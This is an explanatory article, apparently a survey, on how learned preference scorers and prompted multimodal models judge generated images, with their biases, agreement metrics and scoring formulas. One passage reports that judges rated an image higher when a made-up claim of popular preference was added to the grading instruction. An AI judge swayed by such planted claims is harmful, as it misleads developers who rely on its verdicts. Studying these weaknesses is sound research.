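# Biases of Multimodal Models and Learned Preference Scorers as Judges of Generated Images

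## What is being judged, and what counts as a bias

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E or FLUX, is a machine-learning model that produces an image from a written prompt like "a grey cat asleep on a red bench". A generator returns a different image each time it is run on the same prompt, and the quality often varies, so anyone who builds or uses these systems needs a way to tell which images are better. People did this grading at first, but they are slow and expensive, and other models now do most of it.

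A prompted judge is a general multimodal model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, that accepts both images and text and that a researcher prompts to rate an image or choose between images. A learned preference scorer, such as ImageReward, PickScore or HPS, is a usually smaller model that learns from human choices between images and outputs one number for a prompt and an image. VQAScore uses no preference data. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

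The scorers learn from preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 such choices for *Human Preference Score v2*, and Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million for *HPSv3*.

Developers use automatic judges to rank generators, filter data and train generators. LAION, which publishes a huge collection of captioned web images, sorts its English images by the output of an aesthetic predictor. According to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), 1.2 billion image-text pairs score 4.5 or more and only 625,000 score 6.5 or more. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to pick photographs for their dataset, keeping the top 10% in each category, so one automatic judge shaped the training data of another. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues,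 2023) turned its scorer's output into a loss and trained a generator directly to raise the score. A wrong score misplaces a generator on a leaderboard, and in training it pushes the generator towards more of whatever earned that score.

### Two questions, and one pair of images

"Which image is better?" can be a question about faithfulness or about overall preference. Faithfulness is how well an image shows the objects, attributes, counts and relations in the prompt. Overall preference is which image a person likes better all things considered, including looks. Often the same image wins on both, but sometimes the two conflict. To find such conflicts, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs to request things that people normally count as flaws, such as blur or bad light. A generator then made one image from each original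 caption and one from its rewrite.

One of the rewritten prompts specifies a noisy, badly lit picture with no background detail. The image made from the plain caption is prettier but meets none of these requirements. The other image follows the prompt. HPSv3 scores both against the rewritten prompt and gives the prettier image 11.56 and the faithful one 0.17, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15.

Whether that is an error depends on what the judge was asked. Most people might well prefer to look at the clean picture, and Guo and colleagues grant that scorers of this kind do what they were built to do. As an answer about faithfulness, though, the verdict is wrong, and the likely cause is polish, which has no bearing on whether an image shows what the prompt describes. A bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something irrelevant to the question the judge was asked. Sensitivity to lighting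 is appropriate in a judge of overall preference, but it is a bias in a judge of faithfulness unless the prompt mentions lighting. Position bias, a tendency to favour an image because it came first or second, is a bias under either question.

Random error differs from bias because a judge that misreads images at random gets pairs wrong in both directions, and the mistakes tend to cancel over many pairs. At worst, such a judge does as well as chance. A biased judge can do worse, and some do. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired correct images of unusual things with incorrect images of familiar ones. For example, one prompt asks for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect image shows a cat and the wrong branches. People picked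 the correct image in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on the subject area, and PickScore did so in 31% to 34%. With 300 pairs in each area, random guessing would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of trials, so chance cannot explain PickScore's result.

ImageReward (48% to 62%) and VQAScore (47% to 55%) are harder to interpret. A score near 50% could come from guessing, or from real skill offset by a bias towards the familiar image. Roy and colleagues also count ties as failures, so a judge that often gives both images the same rating could fall below 50% without being biased. Frequent ties are unlikely for PickScore, which outputs a decimal number, but they could matter for prompted judges.

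### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement with people is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the judge favours the image that people favoured. Ties complicate this measure. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates the problem for machine translation with a small example that also applies to images. Suppose people give six items the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, while metric A gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and metric B gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The six items form 15 pairs, and people rate six of those pairs as ties.

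- Leave out the tied pairs, and B is right on 9 of 9 and A on 8 of 9.
- Keep them, with credit for a tie where people saw a tie, and A is right on 14 of 15 (0.93) and B on 9 of 15 (0.60).

So the choice of convention reverses the winner. Deutsch and colleagues recommend keeping the ties. Because a metric with decimal outputs almost never produces two equal scores, they add a step called tie calibration, which counts two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold chosen to maximize agreement with people. Image papers often drop ties instead. *Generation Navigator* (2026) counts a gap of less than 0.3 between two ratings as a tie and excludes these close comparisons, which are the hardest to judge. It reports that its multimodal judge matches people on about 70.3% of the rest.

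Correlation coefficients compare whole lists of scores. Pearson's *r* is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and a single extreme point can greatly inflate it. Spearman's ρ applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Both coefficients depend heavily on which scores are compared. Xu and colleagues averaged ImageReward's scores for each of six generators and got exactly the human order, a Spearman correlation of 1.00, while the same scorer agreed with people on only 65% of individual pairs. Averaging over a thousand images removes most of the random error but does not remove a bias that favours one generator's style.

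Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person agree on 70% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. Chance agreement rises when one answer is more common than the other. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters agreed on 95% of choices and kappa was 0.85, which implies chance agreement of about two thirds. Weighted kappa, used for ratings on a scale, penalises a four-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement.

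A judge's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's ratings without ever matching them. If people rate four images 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1 and pairwise accuracy is 100%, but there are no exact matches and unweighted kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance. Something similar happens in practice. The two automatic judges in *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) give different absolute quality ratings but rank the tested models in the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 1.000. The offset in the example is harmless when picking the best of several images, but it causes errors in filtering, because a rule that keeps every image the judge rates 4 or higher would let through every image that people rated 3.

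When each case has a yes-or-no answer and the judge gives a number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "no" case. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the judge tends to rank "no" cases above "yes" cases. On the pairs of Guo and colleagues, where the correct answer was another model's verdict on which image better followed the rewritten prompt, HPSv3 had an AUROC of 0.385. The original HPS had an accuracy of 0.835 but an AUROC of only 0.650. The deliberately flawed image was the correct answer in most of those pairs, so a judge that merely tends to favor flawed images gets a high accuracy.

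### How people rate images, and how far they disagree

All of these measures take human ratings as the standard, and the ratings depend on what raters are asked. For Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, users were asked to click the image they personally preferred. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that raters for the HPS datasets ranked four images with personal taste, match to the text and image quality all in mind. ImageReward's raters scored each image from 1 to 7 for match to the text, "fidelity" and overall quality, then ranked the four to nine images for that prompt. Fidelity here means that the subject is depicted correctly regardless of the prompt, for example that Spider-Man has two legs and a unicorn has one horn. Raters were instructed that in most cases fidelity and harmlessness outweigh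 the match to the text. A learned preference scorer is given no instructions on what to judge, so in effect it judges what its raters were asked to judge, which for all three scorers is some version of overall preference.

People often disagree when judging the same pair of images. On average, two of ImageReward's trained annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%. By the formula above, with chance at 50%, the annotators' figure is a kappa of only about 0.3. A judge that agrees with a single annotator 65% of the time therefore does about as well as a second annotator would. Agreement also depends heavily on how close the images are in quality. Wu and colleagues found agreement of about 62% for some pairs of similarly good generators and 93% when a strong generator was compared with a weak one.

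Raters also disagree when they score single images. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three raters gave identical scores on a five-point scale to about a quarter of the images, though they stayed within one point of each other on about 85%. Agreement also varies with the prompts. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports kappas of 0.57 and 0.58 for two prompt sets and 0.33 for a third. Raters disagree partly because they use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. One person's scores can also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater who scored the same images again six months later matched the earlier scores with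 a weighted kappa of 0.54, apparently having become more critical.

The usual remedy for disagreement among raters is to use more raters and a voting rule. *TIT-Score* (2025) used 15 people per pair; under its strongest rule, an image wins if at least eight of them state a preference and three quarters of those choose it. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, report average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous HPS dataset, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%. This gives cleaner labels, but Guo and colleagues object that discarding disputed pairs removes the very cases where unconventional tastes would show up. Their objection seems right for anyone who wants the scorer to handle unusual requests.

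Adding more raters cannot remove a bias that the raters share. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they considered more attractive higher under both instructions, though the effect was weaker under the fidelity wording (p = 0.028 for the difference). Attractiveness is irrelevant to fidelity, so by the definition above this is a bias in the human ratings. A judge with the same bias would agree with these raters more than a judge without it.

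### The Gecko study

How much does the form alone change the result? Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested this directly. They had people judge images from four generators (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5) on about 2,000 prompts, half of them drawn from existing datasets and half written to test particular skills such as counting or spatial relations. Every form asked about faithfulness, but in a different way:

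- a single rating from 1 to 5;
- a mark on each word of the prompt, aligned or not;
- a list of yes-or-no questions derived from the prompt;
- a side-by-side choice between two images.

The whole exercise produced more than 100,000 annotations.

Wiles and colleagues measured rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the prompts from existing datasets, alpha ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for word marks, from 0.57 to 0.72 for the questions and from 0.36 to 0.78 for the single rating. Agreement was lowest overall for the side-by-side form, with alpha below 0.5 in six of twelve comparisons between generators. In contrast, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that raters agreed more when they compared images than when they rated them singly. The two studies used different statistics, but the difference in what they asked raters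 may explain the conflict better. Comparing images helps people whose scales for beauty differ, whereas checking each word helps people find a missing object.

The ranking of generators also changed. On the prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked above Imagen in the word marks and the 1-to-5 ratings, but below it in the yes-or-no questions and the side-by-side choices. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On the prompts written for particular skills, Imagen ranked higher in all four forms, so the conflict also depends on the prompts.

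The ranking of automatic metrics also changes with the form. The table shows results for prompts from existing datasets. CLIP and PyramidCLIP measure how closely an image and a text match in a shared numerical space, while TIFA and DSG turn the prompt into questions and score the answers.

| Metric | Spearman with 1-to-5 ratings | Accuracy on side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% |
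| PyramidCLIP | 0.27 | 64.3% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| VQAScore (run on Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73.1% |

DSG beats PyramidCLIP comfortably in the first column and loses to it by almost 15 points in the second. Ties probably explain much of this. DSG averages a handful of yes-or-no answers, so two images often get the same score and neither wins. Ties would also explain how TIFA can fall below 50% without any bias. Wiles and colleagues advise anyone on a limited budget to test a metric against at least one form on which people rate images singly and one on which they compare them.

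## How ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and VQAScore compute a score

### CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor

Most of these scorers start from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training moved each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

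Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to grade captions that people and other models had written for photographs. Researchers later applied the same formula to generated images. If v is the image vector and c is the text vector,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 scales that range to 0–1.

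CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions in which one caption was true and the other had a noun phrase replaced by a plausible but false one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87% of pairs. CLIPScore is much worse at detecting errors in how the objects relate to each other. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", which CLIP tends to conflate.

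The text network compresses the whole caption into one vector (512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used) before it is compared with the image. If this vector were just the sum of one contribution per word, "a red cube and a blue sphere" would have the same vector as "a blue cube and a red sphere", and any image would get the same score for both. The real network reads the words in order, so it could in principle distinguish the two captions. But in training it mostly had to distinguish a caption from captions about entirely different things, and a list of the objects is usually enough for that.

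Winoground tests whether a scorer is sensitive to word order. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A scorer passes the image part of an item if it ranks the right image higher for both captions. Lin and colleagues report that people pass 88.5% of the time and CLIPScore 11.5%, while random guessing would pass 25%. CLIPScore does worse than guessing because it usually ranks the same image higher for both captions, which always fails the item.

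LAION's aesthetic predictor uses only the image half of CLIP. According to *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, version 2 adds five small layers on top of the image network, and only those layers are trained. They are trained by regression to predict the ratings from 1 to 10 that people gave to photographs and generated images. The prompt is not an input, so a picture of a dog gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a dog or a bus. This makes the predictor useful as a control, because any agreement between its scores and people's judgments must come from the image alone.

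### ImageReward and the pairwise loss

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a different vision-language model from CLIP, which PickScore and HPS v2 fine-tune. (The tables in Lin and colleagues wrongly list ImageReward under BLIPv2, a later model.) CLIP keeps the text and the image apart until the end, whereas each layer of BLIP's text network also draws on the features of the image, a mechanism called cross-attention. A small network then turns the result into a single number with no fixed upper or lower limit.

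For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a version of ImageReward built on CLIP instead of BLIP. With rankings for about 8,000 prompts, the CLIP version reached 63.0% accuracy. The BLIP version matched that with 1,000 prompts and reached 65.1% with all 8,000. They suggest that part of the gap may come from how BLIP's makers cleaned its original training data.

ImageReward's training prompts and images come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the images generated from them. Paid annotators ranked the images for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 preference pairs. One annotator ranked each set and an inspector checked the work, so a label mostly reflects one person's view.

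For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log sigmoid(s_winner − s_loser), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s_winner is the score of the image that the annotator ranked higher, and s_loser is the score of the other. The sigmoid turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If two images score 0.9 and 0.2, sigmoid(0.9 − 0.2) is 0.67, so the scorer gives the first image a 67% chance of winning. If the annotator chose the first image, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −log 0.33, or about 1.10, and training makes a larger correction, lowering the first image's score and raising the second's.

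This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5.9 and 5.2 would imply the same 67%. The two images in a pair always share a prompt, so the loss does not fix how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. If an image of a cat scores 1.0 and an image of a crowded market scores 0.5, people would not necessarily like the cat more, because scores for the market prompt may be lower in general. Although the training data are comparisons, the finished model scores one image at a time, so it cannot have a position bias.

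ImageReward quickly overfit its training pairs, and Xu and colleagues got the best results by freezing 70% of BLIP's layers.

### PickScore

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who were making images for themselves. Users of its web app typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The version of the dataset used for PickScore has 583,747 training choices by 4,375 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

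PickScore keeps CLIP's design, in a larger version called ViT-H/14. The score is the product of the text vector and the image vector, multiplied by a learned constant T:

s = T × (text vector · image vector)

The constant is needed because cosines differ by so little. With a T of 100, for example, cosines of 0.209 and 0.202 become scores that differ by 0.7. A softmax then converts the two scores into probabilities:

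p̂₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

With two images this is the same as sigmoid(s₁ − s₂), so scores 0.7 apart again give 67%. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far these probabilities are from the user's verdict:

loss = p₁ (log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂ (log p₂ − log p̂₂)

The verdict (p₁, p₂) is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, and the loss then reduces to ImageReward's. This form also handles ties, which count as (0.5, 0.5). The loss for a tie is zero if the scores are equal and about 0.06 if they are 0.7 apart, so PickScore also learns from pairs that people could not choose between.

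Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic have a prompt that appears more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues dealt with repeated prompts by giving each example less weight the more common its prompt is.

PickScore correctly predicted 70.5% of 500 held-out choices, compared with 68.0% for human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman but say the comparison is uneven, because the judges had to guess what someone else had chosen without knowing what that person had in mind when writing the prompt.

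The 70.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because chance on this test is 56.8%, not 50%. A judge earns one point for matching the user's verdict and half a point when only one of them declares a tie. A judge that always declares a tie would therefore score above 50%. The aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8%. Kirstain and colleagues tuned the tie threshold separately for each scorer, so the best setting for that predictor may have been to call every pair a tie.

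PickScore combines the preferences of thousands of users into a single score. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same data to fit a separate scorer to each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices.

### HPS, from v1 to v3

The original Human Preference Score (HPS) came out shortly before ImageReward and PickScore. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, took their data from a Discord channel where a bot ran Stable Diffusion. Users typed a prompt, usually got four images, and sent one back for refinement. The researchers treated that image as the preferred one and collected 25,205 such choices. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to bring the chosen image's vector closer to the prompt's and move the rejected ones away. HPS is the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned model's image and prompt vectors, multiplied by 100.

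Wu, Sun and colleagues found that HPS gives more weight than CLIPScore to how an image looks and less to how directly it matches the prompt. They described this as a drawback of learning from preferences.

HPS v2 uses the larger CLIP ViT-H/14 and a loss of the same form as PickScore's, but the data changed more. Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 people to rank and check images, and their training set combined images from four generators (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion) with real photographs.

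Under their written instructions, these annotators were to rank a clearly better-looking and better-formed image higher, even if the other image matched the prompt better. They were to rely on the prompt mainly when the images were about equally attractive. In one example from the instructions, the prompt is "A cat with two horns on its head", and an image that shows elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurry, badly deformed one.

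Wu, Hao and colleagues also instructed ChatGPT to remove modifiers from the prompts, such as those about sharpness, light and image quality, because many prompts consisted largely of style words. For example, 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski. The cleaning made the prompts easier for annotators to read, but it left HPS v2 with few training examples in which the prompt asked for a particular kind of light or blur.

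HPS v2.1, which many later papers use, is an updated set of weights for the same CLIP model.

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, instead of CLIP. Qwen2-VL-7B processes pieces of the image and words of the prompt in the same layers, so if the prompt asks for a red cube, "red" can interact with the part of the image that shows the cube. HPSv3 accepts images at up to 448 by 448 pixels, while HPS v2 shrinks them to 224 by 224, which can hide a malformed hand.

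HPSv3 outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each image instead of a single score. The probability that one image wins is the average of sigmoid(s₁ − s₂) over all the values the two scores might take. With means of 0.9 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 1, the probability is about 63%, down from 67% in the earlier example. Larger standard deviations reduce the training loss when the model picks the wrong image, so the model can use them to limit the effect of pairs whose labels look unreliable.

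Ma and colleagues tested how much each change contributed. On their own test set, CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on the new data reached 63.5%, and the full HPSv3 reached 76.9%. Without modeling uncertainty, Qwen2-VL-7B still reached 76.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the backbone. But the smaller vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B reached only 66.3%, and it did slightly or clearly worse than CLIP on the test sets of ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPS v2.

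The table gives each scorer's accuracy on the test set from its own paper, beside the human figure from the same paper.

| Scorer | Backbone | Who chose | Scorer's accuracy | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Discord users | 43.5% (chance 26.1%) | 42.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | paid annotators | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | web app users | 70.5% (chance 56.8%) | 68.0% |
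| HPS v2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | paid annotators | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | paid annotators, Midjourney users | 76.9% | 76.5% |

The scorers all roughly equal or beat the human agreement rate, but this does not show that they judge images as well as people do. For HPS v2, the human rate is the agreement between two individual annotators. Each annotator has personal preferences, whereas a scorer trained on many people's choices learns what those choices have in common. When Wu, Hao and colleagues compared one person with the average ranking of the group, agreement rose to 85.0%, higher than HPS v2's. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured the human rate of 65.3% on different prompts from those used to test the scorer.

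The comparison for HPSv3 is the weakest. The 76.5% is the average agreement among annotators, but Ma and colleagues say that choices in their dataset had to meet a 90% agreement threshold. If the threshold also applies to the test pairs, a typical annotator would get about nine in ten of them right, and HPSv3 would be well below human level.

### VQAScore

VQAScore often appears in the same results tables as ImageReward and PickScore, but it is not trained on preferences. It uses a model that has learned to answer questions about images. Lin and colleagues insert the prompt into a fixed template:

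Does this figure show "{text}"? Please answer yes or no.

The score is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question)

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it outputs one, so VQAScore can read the probability of "yes" directly instead of prompting the model for a rating. This also gets around these models' common tendency to answer "yes" too often. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open question-answering model, tended to answer "yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no". If such a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.97 for a faithful image and 0.90 for an unfaithful one, it would answer "yes" for both, but VQAScore would still rank the faithful image higher.

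VQAScore can be computed with many models, and the results depend on which one is used. Lin and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 from CLIP's image network and the 11-billion-parameter language model FlanT5, and trained it on 665,000 examples from public question-answering datasets. CLIP-FlanT5 avoids CLIP's problem with word order because its language model receives many separate pieces of the image instead of one summary vector. The image and the question can each affect how CLIP-FlanT5 processes the other. In LLaVA-1.5, the question cannot affect how the model processes the image, because the image comes first and each piece of input can draw only on what came before it.

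CLIP-FlanT5 passes the image part of Winoground 57.5% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 passes it 41.3% of the time, compared with 11.5% for CLIPScore and 88.5% for people.

The closest thing VQAScore has to its own preference test set is GenAI-Bench, for which Lin and colleagues had three people rate how well each image matches its description on a scale of 1 to 5. On 527 prompts, VQAScore ordered 63.3% of pairs as the raters did and CLIPScore ordered 52.2%, counting ties by the method of Deutsch and colleagues. Agreement among the raters was 0.72 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is not on the same scale as accuracy.

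### What the labels reward

A preference pair records which image an annotator chose but not why. The annotator may have chosen it because it has the right number of dogs or because the lighting is nicer, and the loss is the same in both cases. If the better-looking image wins most of the training pairs, a scorer can get a low loss mainly by learning to score visual appeal.

Testing two models that were not trained on the preference labels gives a rough idea of what those labels contain. CLIP was trained to match images with text, while the aesthetic predictor does not receive the prompt. Ma and colleagues report results for both on four test sets.

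| Test set | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| HPS v2 | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| HPSv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% |

On the HPS v2 test set, the aesthetic predictor even beats ImageReward, which gets 74.0%. This fits the instructions to put looks first. Another likely reason is that the test images come from nine generators of very uneven quality, so in many pairs one image is visibly worse regardless of the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, the aesthetic predictor does no better than chance. The HPS models therefore probably favor looks most strongly, and PickScore less so. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes even when they matched the prompt less well.

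Wu, Hao and colleagues found similar evidence when they varied how many layers of each CLIP network could change during training. With both networks partly free, HPS v2 reached 83.3% accuracy. Freezing the image network's layers lowered this to 78.4%, but freezing the text network's layers lowered it only to 82.9%, so training the text network added almost nothing. One way a CLIP-based scorer can learn to reward looks is through a direction that the text vectors of all prompts share. If training moves the vectors of attractive images towards that direction, their scores rise whatever the prompt says.

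Lin and colleagues found that ImageReward passes the image part of Winoground 15.3% of the time, PickScore 12.5% and HPS v2 7.8%. All three are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they too tend to rank the same image higher for both captions. ImageReward's cross-attention should make it better at relations than the CLIP-based scorers, and it does score slightly higher. But cross-attention only lets the model use the prompt, and how much that helps in training depends on the labels.

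The same applies to HPSv3. Its backbone can interpret a request for a noisy, badly lit picture, yet HPSv3 strongly favoured the clean image in the example from Guo and colleagues. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues reused the prompts from HPS v2, from which ChatGPT had removed such requests.

VQAScore should be less open to this problem, because its question is only about content and its training did not reward choosing attractive images. The probability of "Yes" may still fall if an image is blurry or its subject looks unusual, which could explain VQAScore's chance-level results on Roy and colleagues' pairs. VQAScore is also unsuited to choosing between two faithful images, since Lin and colleagues list aesthetics among the things it does not evaluate.

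## How a prompted multimodal model reaches a verdict

A researcher can change what a prompted multimodal model judges by editing the prompt, whereas a learned preference scorer has to be retrained. The same prompted model can therefore grade faithfulness in one run and overall preference in the next. But its verdict can also depend on the wording of the request, the order of the images and the form of the answer.

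### From pixels to a written rating

The judge's image encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each one into a vector. Another network converts these vectors into image tokens, which the language model can process alongside words. For example, an image of 336 by 336 pixels divided into squares 14 pixels wide becomes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. Grading instructions cannot recover details lost at this stage.

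The language model then processes the image tokens, the prompt used to generate the image and the grading instruction. Anything in the instruction can affect the result. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges on existing pictures that a model had been instructed to edit. When they added a made-up claim that most people favoured an image, all five judges rated it higher.

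The judge writes its answer one token at a time, and the software often picks each token partly at random, so the same judge can rate the same image differently on another run. Huang and colleagues repeated 200 requests unchanged, with the randomness setting at zero for every judge that allowed it (GPT-5.5 did not). On a 10-point scale, ratings changed by an average of about 1 point for GPT-5.5, 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.2 for Kimi K2.5.

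### VIEScore

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, published an early and widely used set of grading instructions. For text-to-image generation, VIEScore makes two requests. The first includes the image and its prompt, and the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the image follows the prompt. The second includes only the image, and the judge gives one rating for naturalness (light, shadow, sense of distance) and one for freedom from artifacts such as distortion or unusual body parts. The overall score is

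O = √(lowest faithfulness rating × lowest quality rating)

If an image gets 9 for faithfulness, 8 for naturalness and 4 for artifacts, the overall score is √(9 × 4) = 6, while a plain average would be 7. An image that ignores the prompt completely gets 0 overall, no matter how good it looks.

Ku and colleagues left the prompt out of the second request because extra material made the judges' ratings agree less with human ratings. In image editing, GPT-4V's quality ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 when it received only the finished image, and at 0.23 when it also received the original image and the instruction. In text-to-image generation, adding a worked example lowered GPT-4o's correlation for quality from 0.25 to 0.03.

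Without the example, GPT-4o's faithfulness ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, the same as human raters had with each other. For quality ratings, the correlation was 0.25 between GPT-4o and human raters and 0.36 among human raters. The images came from five generators from 2022 and 2023, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, so these results may not hold for newer images with subtler flaws.

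Ku and colleagues define VIEScore as producing a justification and then a score, but their template puts the score first. In that order, the justification cannot influence the score unless the model reasons privately before answering. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the reasoning first. The instructions for MJ-Bench, a benchmark for image judges, reprinted in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), put the analysis before the rating for a single image but after the verdict for a pair.

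### One rating or several criteria

A judge that gives a single rating has to decide what to check and how much each flaw matters. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, split the task into steps. GPT-4o lists the objects, attributes and relations in the prompt and turns them into questions. It then describes the image, answers the questions, and scores each answer from 0 to 10 with an explanation. Finally, it combines these into separate scores for appearance, attributes and relations, plus an overall score.

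Tu and colleagues found that MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model, struggled mainly with deciding what to check. It did about as well as GPT-4o when GPT-4o supplied the checklist, but much worse when it wrote its own, partly because it kept repeating items.

Separating the steps is also meant to keep the judge from basing its answers on the prompt instead of the image. If the judge has seen a prompt for a black cat, it may answer "black" when asked for the cat's colour, whatever the image shows. Separation does not always prevent this error. In Tu and colleagues' own illustration, the prompt is for a cat standing on a car, and GPT-4o describes the cat in the image as sitting. When asked whether the cat is standing, it still answers yes, and the relation gets 9 out of 10.

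### How many images the judge sees

A judge can rate each image alone (single-image scoring), pick the better of two images (pairwise comparison), or compare an image with a reference. Most text-to-image prompts have no single correct picture to use as a reference, but one is useful when the image has to show a particular person or object. In those cases, VIEScore gives the judge a picture of the subject and adds a rating for resemblance. Ku and colleagues found that judges often missed small differences between two images and sometimes treated an edited image as identical to the original.

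Single-image scoring is cheap and always produces a consistent ranking. Eight images need eight requests, whereas comparing every pair in both orders needs 56. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. GenArena turns the verdicts into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

Here R_i and R_j are the two generators' ratings. Li and colleagues choose the ratings that best fit all the verdicts. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

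Showing all the images at once takes only one request, but then a poor image can change which of the good ones wins. Chang and colleagues took three good images for a prompt and added a fourth that the judge rated worse than the top two. They repeated this with up to fifty different poor images. In 40% of sets, the winner chosen by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, depended on which poor image they added. When they used fifty nearly identical copies of one poor image, the winner varied in only 9% of sets.

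### Why whole-number ratings produce ties

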